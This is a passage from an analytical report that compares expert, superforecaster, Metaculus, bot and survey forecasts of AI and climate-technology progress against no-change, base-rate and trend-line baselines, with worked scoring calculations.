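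The results for MATH and MMLU fit a longer pattern. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on the same two benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their forecast for MATH in June 2022 as 12.7%, and many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far above their range, and by 2023 it had reached 69.6%. The XPT began in June 2022, so its participants could have learned from that error.

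Accounts differ on who did worst in Steinhardt's contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts were less accurate than the forecasters, while Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters were the least accurate and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. The XPT results and more recent ones fit Sarma and colleagues' account better. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less.

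By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, so the medians were 32 and 60 times the actual figure.

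In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the speed of their own field, and AI may be a field where progress happened to be fast. The four AI outcomes all went in the same direction, so they can't show whether the experts did better because of this optimism or because of real expertise. Even within AI, Metaculus users underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated other measures such as computing power, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

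### Did the questions favour simple rules?

The published outcomes allow a partial test of the institute's explanation that rare events and slow-moving quantities favoured the simple rules.

The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks. The record score on a test cannot fall, so a sensible forecast is never below the current record. Participants' forecasts were too low, and the no-change forecast was at least as low as theirs. On the Olympiad, a no-change probability of zero would have had a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The superforecasters' 2.3% would have scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would have scored 0.84, which are also poor scores.

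The no-change forecast did much better on climate technology. Unless direct air capture had shrunk since 2022, the forecast was between zero and 0.01 million tonnes, which is almost exactly right. For hydrogen, it was closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' median if the 2022 cost was between $4.50 and $10.50. Participants expected progress, so the cost was probably above $4.50.

To match or beat individuals over all 38 questions, the no-change rule therefore had to make up for its AI losses elsewhere. Slow climate technologies account for some of that. Rare events probably account for more, and simple arithmetic shows how. Take a set of yes-or-no questions in which a share $f$ of the events happen. Someone who gives every event the probability $p$ has an average Brier score of

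$$f-2fp+p^2,$$

while always saying zero scores $f$. Zero is the better forecast whenever $p$ is more than twice $f$. If one event in 38 happens, always saying zero beats always saying anything above 5.3%. If none happens, zero beats every other forecast, including a perfectly reasonable 1%.

The no-change rule's advantage is tiny when forecasters give low probabilities. Someone who says 2% about an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004 worse than the rule, and a single error on a more uncertain question would outweigh that. But the institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, and the size of the advantage could depend on how it calculated them. If it standardised the scores separately for each question, a gap of 0.0004 on a question where everyone gave low probabilities could count for as much as a gap of 0.1 on a question where people strongly disagreed. The no-change rule could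 then build up a large advantage over many questions about rare events. If the institute averaged the raw scores first, the advantage from those questions would stay small.

The explanation is plausible for the no-change rule but less convincing for the trend rule. A trend line suits fast, steady growth as well as slow variables, so the trend rule may have done well on both the AI and the climate questions. Scores for each rule by subject would settle this, but the institute's summary gives only overall results.

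Participants knew the questions and could have given the no-change answer wherever they thought it was best, so the mix of questions doesn't excuse them either. On carbon capture, most of them forecast a boom in a technology that was barely operating. The mix does limit how far the result applies to other questions. A no-change rule that matches experts on questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and slow-moving technologies could still be a poor guide to next year's AI models. The XPT benchmarks are better evidence for those.

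### Adding the rules to the median

The institute's summary reports no test of adding either rule to the participants' median, but its results give some idea of what such a test might find.

The trend rule looks like the better candidate for averaging with the median. If the two were about equally accurate, as the lack of a detectable difference suggests, an equal-weight average should reduce the typical error by 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 13% if the correlation is 0.5. The benefit would be smaller if the trend rule also tended to underestimate AI, as the participants did, and that would depend on the period used to fit the trend. Many of Todd's forecasts from early 2025 underestimated progress because they were about halfway between an older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and AI kept to the faster one.

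Participants did not simply copy trend lines, which is promising for the correlation. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with trend estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization. Both groups of participants expected spending on AI training to grow more slowly than those estimates.

Averaging in a no-change forecast would have had opposite effects in the two fields. On direct air capture, an equal-weight average with a no-change forecast of 0.01 million tonnes would have cut the superforecasters' median from 0.32 to about 0.17 million tonnes and halved their error. On the Olympiad, the same averaging would have lowered the experts' probability from 8.6% to 4.3% and worsened their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.92. The overall effect depends on how many questions of each kind the tournament included.

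Averaging with a no-change rule would have corrected excessive optimism about carbon capture, where a mistake mainly leads to disappointment or wasted investment. It would also have made forecasters slower to expect AI abilities that need safeguards ready in time, which matters more for AI risk. An organiser could reasonably use the rule for slow technologies and leave it out for AI benchmarks, as long as they choose before seeing the results. If they chose after seeing that AI scores rose and carbon capture stalled, they could make almost any combination look good.

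### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Accuracy on near-term questions has so far not shown whose estimates of long-term risk deserve more trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100.

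The XPT results make a strong relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk unlikely, but a modest one could easily exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant. If half of the variation in the accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14 and would probably not be significant.

The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks don't show that they were right to be more worried about AI. Predicting a test score takes different knowledge from predicting whether people will lose control of AI systems or use them to cause mass deaths, so a person could be right about the pace of progress and wrong about its dangers. The experts' poorer forecasts of climate technology also show that people can expect rapid change without being well informed.

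The tournament had one indirect measure of forecast quality for questions that will not resolve for decades, which was how well participants predicted other people's views. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute reported that participants who were better at this gave lower estimates of risk. Their skill might be a sign of good judgment in general. The result might equally mean that people who understand the majority view are more likely to share it, and the majority can be wrong.

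The simple rules do not resolve this difficulty. A no-change rule gives human extinction a probability of zero at every horizon, and its good results on three-year questions are not evidence that zero is right for 2100. A trend line cannot be fitted because there is no series of past human extinctions.

The next large group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. They include questions on global temperatures, labour force participation in rich countries, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which superforecasters and experts both expected to be about two. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the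 answer is no, the scores will be nearly the same, at a perfect 0 for a no-change forecast, 0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the experts. If it is yes, they will be 1, 0.98 and 0.83.

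## Metaculus questions about AI

By 2023 Metaculus had 152 resolved questions on AI alone, compared with the XPT's 38 on many subjects. It had also published two forecasts on the same questions, pooled by different methods. Its record therefore offers evidence on how well a crowd forecasts AI and how much the pooling method matters.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent forecasts and excludes bots by default. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not influence later ones.

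Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the $n$th a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 100 forecasts, the newest 12 have about half of the total weight. A trend line entered as an ordinary forecast on the first day would soon have almost no influence unless someone kept resubmitting it.

The weighted forecast, which Metaculus called the "Metaculus prediction", gave more weight to users with better track records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it performed almost the same as the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108.

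### The 2023 analysis by Metaculus

In an earlier analysis of some AI questions, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237, and critics described its performance as near chance. Three Metaculus employees replied by scoring the forecasts on every resolved AI question on the site. These included 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions about quantities, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The subjects included AI capabilities, funding, company strategy, legislation and export bans.

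| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Ranked probability score, 88 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or a uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The result for quantities is unlikely to be due to luck. When Metaculus resampled the questions, the community did as badly as the uniform guess in less than 0.1% of the samples.

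The community's Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions is compatible with perfect calibration. Metaculus simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But good calibration alone shows little skill, because someone who always states the overall frequency of events is also well calibrated, despite being unable to tell a likely event from an unlikely one.

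Weighting by track record helped on yes-or-no questions but slightly hurt on questions about quantities. One of the employees later explained that the community had been overconfident on the quantity questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had made this worse. Here too, calculated weights did not reliably beat a simple median.

### A base rate as the opponent

A base rate is somewhat harder to beat than a coin flip. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, calculated one for each yes-or-no question on Metaculus. The reference class was every Metaculus question that shared at least one category with the new one and had already resolved when the new one was published. The forecast was the share of those that had resolved yes, after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no (the rule of succession), and it stayed the same until the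 question closed.

| Questions | Base-rate rule | Community | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, whole life of the question | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| AI, one-tenth of the way through | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.182 |
| All subjects, whole life | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| All subjects, one-tenth of the way through | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because Grilo could apply the rule to only 56 of the 64 AI questions and 1,372 of the 1,735 questions overall. Grilo's figure for the weighted prediction on AI is lower than the 0.182 that Metaculus published, but both are much better than the community's score.

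The rule itself performed poorly. About 34% of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 34% would have scored about 0.224, better than the rule's 0.247. Nobody could have known the 34% in advance, but the difference suggests that splitting the history into categories added noise. A new category also starts at 50%, because it has no resolved questions.

Grilo tried a second version that moved steadily from the base rate to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, by the time the question closed. This is reasonable for questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?", since an event becomes less likely as time runs out. It scored 0.285 on AI and 0.291 overall, both worse than forecasting 50% every time. The rule reached zero when the question closed to new forecasts, often well before the date named in the question, so it ruled out many events that could still happen. A plain no-change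 forecast would have done even worse, at 0.34. The no-change rule's respectable result in the XPT does not carry over to Metaculus's mix of questions.

### Why the margin was smaller on AI

The Metaculus community's error was 49% lower than the rule's across all subjects, but only 15% lower on AI. The rule scored almost the same in both cases, so the gap was smaller on AI because the community's forecasts were less accurate there.

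Late news accounts for some of the community's worse score on AI. On many subjects the answer becomes fairly clear before a question closes. Over all subjects, the community's score was 0.033 better across the whole life of a question than at the one-tenth mark, but on AI it was only 0.016 better. Most of the gap was there early on, however, because the community was already 0.066 worse on AI at the one-tenth mark, about four-fifths of the eventual gap of 0.083.

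Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder. That is probably true, but it can't be the full explanation, because the weighted prediction used the same users' forecasts on the same questions and scored 0.160. Some users evidently knew more about AI than the median reflected. On other subjects the median was nearly as good as the weighted prediction, perhaps because more users knew about those subjects. With only 64 AI questions, chance could also have produced part of the gap.

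The base-rate rule beat the community in two small groups of AI questions. On seven questions labelled "AI Milestones", the rule scored 0.200 and the community 0.219. On seven questions from a series about ambiguity in AI, the rule scored 0.144 and the community 0.203, while a version of the rule that moved its forecasts towards 0 or 1 scored 0.048. That 0.048 implies that all seven questions resolved in the direction the base rate favoured. Groups this small are weak evidence about which method is better, but they show how easily someone could find a set of questions on which a simple rule wins.

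### Would adding the base rate have helped?

Grilo scored the forecasts separately and did not test a combination. The scores still put limits on the answer. For an equal-weight average, the earlier condition was that the difference between the two Brier scores must be less than half of $D$, the average squared difference between the two probabilities. If the baseline instead gets a weight $w$, the condition becomes

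$$B_2-B_1<(1-w)\,D.$$

On AI questions, the rule's score was 0.038 worse than the community's. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weight would have improved on the community's score only if they typically differed by more than about 28 percentage points. Giving the rule a weight of 10% lowers that threshold to about 21 points. Across all subjects, the threshold for an equal-weight average is about 49 points, which is hard to reach unless the community was very confident on most questions.

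A large difference is useful only if the community was overconfident. If its probabilities were well calibrated and already took account of the base rate, then on average $D$ equals $B_2-B_1$, the condition fails for every positive weight, and adding the rule can only make the forecasts worse. Metaculus could not reject perfect calibration on its AI questions, but with only 64 questions, moderate overconfidence could easily go undetected. So there is no good evidence that adding this base rate would have improved the community's AI forecasts. Across all subjects, giving it half the weight would almost certainly have made the community's forecasts worse.

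### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Open Philanthropy's tournament is more informative than Brier scores, which don't show whether a crowd expects too much progress or too little. The organisation commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the percentile at which each result fell in the weighted prediction, as it stood when the question closed. If the forecasts are unbiased, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles.

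Over all 69 questions they were, but this concealed errors in opposite directions:

| Type of question | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, within the range of chance |

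An organiser who estimated a single bias correction from all the questions would have found no bias to correct. A correction estimated from the benchmark questions alone would have raised the forecasts, and applying it to the supercomputer questions would have made those forecasts worse.

The findings on computing power and publications may have little bearing on AI itself. Prieto points out that the fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations and that some have no graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the forecasts also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The benchmark result is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, and it is consistent with the XPT.

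Accuracy was mediocre despite the prizes. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on Metaculus. A uniform guess scores zero, and higher is better. When the result fell below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. The forecasters' ranges were therefore too narrow on the low side, and widening them based on past errors might have helped more than changing the central estimate.

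Forecasts on questions with 100 forecasters were no more accurate than those on questions with 25. Accuracy also did not fall on questions with longer waits between closing and resolution, though few of the questions with the longest waits had resolved at the time of the analysis.

### A uniform guess is a weak opponent

All these comparisons use baselines that contain almost no information about AI. A uniform guess, for instance, ignores the latest value of the quantity being forecast. A trend line uses that value and the recent rate of change, which a sensible forecaster would look up first. Forecasts can therefore beat the uniform guess and still be less accurate than the trend line.

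The range the question writer chose also affects how hard the uniform guess is to beat. Suppose someone forecast a benchmark score of exactly 30, and the score turns out to be 25.

| Range of the question | Score of the forecast of 30 | Score of the uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The same forecast gets a worse rescaled continuous ranked probability score than the uniform guess on the narrow range and a much better one on the wide range, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same in both cases.

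A trend line reduced to its central value would have matched the community's 0.096 if it had missed by an average of 9.6% of the question's range. On a benchmark question with a range of 0 to 100, that is 9.6 points. Many short-term trend lines could plausibly do that well, and one with a sensible spread could miss by somewhat more and still match the community. Trend lines would do much worse on questions where the trend broke soon after the question opened.

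Neither Metaculus nor Prieto scored a trend line on these questions, so we don't know whether the community's forecasts were more accurate than one. An analyst could still run the test, but it would be awkward, because they would have to reconstruct what data were available on each date and choose the fitting window without looking at the results. A trend line is also not useful for questions such as whether a government will ban an export, for which a base rate is the natural baseline.

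Metaculus still uses weak baselines for some purposes. Its "Baseline score" compares a forecaster with chance. Its "peer score" is more demanding because it compares forecasters with each other on the same questions. The community prediction has an average peer score of 14.8, where zero is average accuracy, and according to Metaculus it has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. This is strong evidence for pooling forecasts, but peer scores don't measure a trend line's performance unless someone enters the trend line as a competitor.

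### Bot teams of different sizes

More recent Metaculus results come from its tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs that use AI models to research a question and estimate a probability. The tournaments cover politics, sport, economics and other subjects as well as AI, so their results do not update the 2023 record on AI. The results do show how adding weaker forecasters affects a pooled forecast.

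Metaculus chooses a team of bots by their scores on one set of questions, then compares the team with ten professional forecasters on another set. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the unweighted median of the bots' forecasts. Its score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

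*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the professionals gave an 80% probability to something that happened, a score of −0.26 would be equivalent to the bots giving it 79.8%, and −12.08 to 70.9%.

The spring tournament had a similar pattern. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, and levelled off at about 50.

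The first few additions probably helped, even though each new member had a worse record than those already on the team, as one would expect if errors partly cancel. It also seems safe to conclude that a median does not protect a pool from its weaker members once they are the majority. The ten best bots were less than 4% of the summer field, so their forecasts hardly affected the full team's result.

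However, the fall from −0.26 to −12.08 came from adding 264 bots, so it is a poor guide to the effect of adding one baseline. A single baseline would move the median of ten bots only slightly, as it would in a panel of a hundred people. If the two middle forecasts were 4 percentage points apart, the median could move by at most 2 points.

Giving the baseline a fixed share of the weight has a larger effect, which depends on the baseline. Suppose a well-calibrated team says 80%, and an organiser gives 10% of the weight to a no-change forecast of 0%. The combined forecast is 72%, and the average loss is 1.7 points on the scale above, several times the gap between the ten best bots and the professionals. If the team says 5%, the average loss is 0.03 points. A team that tended to overestimate the chance of change would lose less, and could gain.

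Many bots use the same few AI models and similar news searches, so their errors are probably related, and the hundredth bot may add little to the first ten. A trend line's errors might be less closely related to the bots' errors. But Metaculus itself ran 65 of the bots in the spring tournament, and its prompt told them to work out what would happen if nothing changed and to give that outcome extra weight. Adding a no-change forecast to a team of such bots would partly count the same idea twice.

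Metaculus suggests that future tests look for strong forecasters that complement each other, instead of adding bots in order of rank. An organiser could test whether a baseline complements the bots by fixing a trend line or base rate for each suitable question in advance, using the qualifying questions to choose its weight, and then scoring the ten-bot team with and without it on the questions that the professionals answered. A season has only about 100 such questions, and fewer suit a trend line, so detecting a small benefit would probably take several seasons.

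## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Survey organisers choose the questions and usually the people they invite, so a survey can reflect the views of a whole profession more closely than Metaculus, where people choose which questions to answer. Three surveys have asked about AI progress over periods from one year to several decades, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the forecasts with simple baselines.

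### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when AI will reach certain milestones. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group writes to every author it can contact from a set of leading publication venues, so it does not have to judge who counts as an expert. The invitation obscures the topic so that people with strong views about AI's future have no special reason to reply. Payments and repeated reminders also help keep the sample representative. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

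AI Impacts asks researchers either for the year by which a milestone will be feasible with a given probability or for the probability that it will be feasible by a given year. It also uses two definitions of human-level performance. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the definitions are similar, researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Averaging in a baseline that moved either date by five or ten years would matter much less than the choice of definition.

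The results of the December 2024 survey came out in 2026. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part, and that their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054.

It took 21 months. In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve one of the seven (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The result shows that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", or become infinite after a finite time. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. A task has to be feasible before anyone can do it, so the researchers' error about when it would become feasible was at least as large as these dates suggest.

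Neither a no-change rule nor a trend line would have suited this question any better than it suited the XPT's question about the Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who extended the trend in test scores would still have had to decide what score meant that a model could do original research. Todd, who gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

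### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute that ran the XPT began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and on many questions they gave 25th and 75th percentile forecasts as well as a median.

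One early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Despite this disagreement, most of the panel's forecasts were too low. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early.

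A trend line on the log-odds scale would have been closer, though still too slow. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, lists a score of 24% for OpenAI's o3 model at the end of 2024 and a best score of 40.7% a year later. Extending that trend gives 54% by September 2026, 75% in late 2027 and 97% by the end of 2030. The experts could not have drawn this line when they answered because the second score did not exist yet. But at the start of 2026, averaging the line's 97% for 2030 with the experts' 75% would have moved the forecast in the right direction, to 86%.

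LEAP's fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast for the best AI score as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference.

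According to a comment below the institute's post, the 33% came from a test of only 15 problems, of which the leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey and GPT-5.2 solved five. The no-change forecast was therefore about 7%, and averaging it with the experts' 14% would have given about 10%, further from the result than the experts' own forecast. Luck probably doesn't explain much of the experts' miss, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about one time in twenty.

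The experts' forecasts on the Millennium problems were better than those of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

The base rate for this question rests on a single event. Murphy and colleagues note that only one of the seven problems had been solved since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. One solution in 25 years, treated as a constant rate, implies a 45% chance that people or AI would solve another in the following 15 years. It implies about 9% for the period to the end of 2027, close to Todd's 7%. The experts' 60% was above the base rate because they expected AI to change it, and averaging the two would have lowered their forecast to about 53%. At the same constant rate, the even-odds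 date for another solution is about 2042. Averaging that with the researchers' 2054 estimate would have made the estimate more accurate but still many years too late.

LEAP's questions about general AI progress are harder to check. One described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked respondents to predict what the panel would say in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The white paper first reported the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. After criticism from a writer known as titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure can't be meaningfully averaged with a base rate for rapid technological change, because it is a forecast of panelists' answers, not a probability of rapid change. The institute's *Experts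 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that repeated a question from the first about AI's effect on society by 2040, which will show how the panel's views have moved.

### The AI Digest survey on 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, though every question was optional. The forecasts covered only about a year, so all the benchmark questions had results by early 2026.

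The AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of these had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. One might expect such a group to overestimate short-term progress.

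Five of the survey questions were about benchmarks: FrontierMath, RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems), SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to fix), Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and OSWorld (everyday computer tasks). The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

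The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue, where the median forecast was furthest off. The survey's questions about OpenAI's official risk levels had mixed results.

### Averaging the forecasts with the latest value

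The published results allow a simple test of whether a no-change forecast would have improved the median forecast. This report's calculation, which does not come from the AI Digest or Epoch AI, gives equal weight to the median forecast and the latest value in Epoch AI's table, including o3's scores. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, or what they would take in over a full year at the current rate. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

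| Question | Latest value | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 33.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 20.1 |
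| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Averaging the median with the latest value reduced the error on two of the seven questions and increased it on the other five. On those five, the result was above the median and the latest value was below it, so giving the latest value any weight increased the error. A smaller weight would still have reduced the error on the other two.

How much averaging improves the SWE-bench Verified forecast depends on which score counts as the latest. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept o3's 71.7%, because OpenAI had given the model five attempts at each problem and counted the best. The highest score they accepted in December 2024 was 62%. Averaging the median with 62% gives 75%, which is slightly closer to the result than the median alone. Averaging it with 55%, the record when the survey opened, gives a worse forecast than the median alone.

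The no-change rule succeeded more clearly on public concern, where it would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to affect jobs. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Such rounding matters little when a quantity is near 50%, but it can inflate a forecast several-fold when the quantity is below 1%. Comparing the forecast with the latest value is a useful check in such cases.

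The FrontierMath forecasts are best split into two groups, because o3 was announced partway through the survey. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The almost perfect 40% combined the two groups. Only the later respondents could have known o3's score of 24%, so it is fairer to average that score with their forecasts alone. That gives about 37%, which cuts their error from roughly 10 points to 3 or 4. The no-change rule therefore helped people who had just seen a sudden jump and expected too much further progress. It would not have helped the earlier group, whose forecasts were already much too low.

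OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores before and after are not strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result comes from only five of the original seven tasks. AI was improving too fast on these benchmarks for averaging with the latest value to work well, and neither problem seems large enough to change that conclusion.

### Trend lines for FrontierMath and Cybench

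A trend line should suit these benchmarks better than a no-change forecast, but there was very little data to fit one in December 2024. FrontierMath was new and had only two record scores, 2% and then o3's 24% about a month later. This is a rise from −3.89 to −1.15 on the log-odds scale. Continuing at that pace would have given 83% after another month and practically 100% by the end of 2025. Averaging the end-of-2025 forecast with the median gives 70%, which is 29 points too high.

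For Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released the tested version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and OpenAI released o1 in December, so a line through the two scores rises by 0.42 in log-odds every two months. Extending the line by another year gives 91% for December 2025, when the actual result was 82%. Averaging the 91% with the respondents' median forecast of 62% gives 76%, which would have cut the median's error from 20 points to less than 6.

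The same method failed badly on one benchmark and worked well on the other. Two scores a month or two apart are a poor guide to the next year, because the slope mostly reflects whichever model came out last. A longer fitting window might have helped, and OSWorld had one. Its best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year, which is 0.84 in log-odds over eight months (1.27 a year). Applying that pace to the other two benchmarks gives more sensible forecasts.

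| Benchmark | Line through its own two scores | Line at OSWorld's pace | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | almost 100% | 53% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | 91% | 74% | 62% | 82% |

Averaging the median forecast with the trend line at OSWorld's pace would have increased the error on FrontierMath from less than 1 point to about 6, and reduced it on Cybench from 20 to about 14. On OSWorld itself, the line leads to 54%, which is further from the result of 72.6% than the median was. But if the 24.5% score had come two months earlier, the line would be steeper and lead to 70%. Over the three benchmarks, the average error of the combined forecast is about 12 points, compared with 11 for the median alone. The choice to use OSWorld's pace was also made after the results were known.

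These trend lines hurt the group's forecasts much less than the latest values did, but they didn't clearly improve them. They might have been more useful to individual respondents. On Cybench, rather than extrapolating from past progress, some respondents argued that the tasks were very hard, and many thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. On RE-Bench, some forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score, which a trend line fitted with that ceiling could not have exceeded.

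### Revenue and out-of-date starting values

The largest error in the AI Digest survey was on revenue. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents had extended a trend of revenue doubling or tripling each year.

The survey also gave respondents an out-of-date starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With hindsight, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of the year (about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion respectively).

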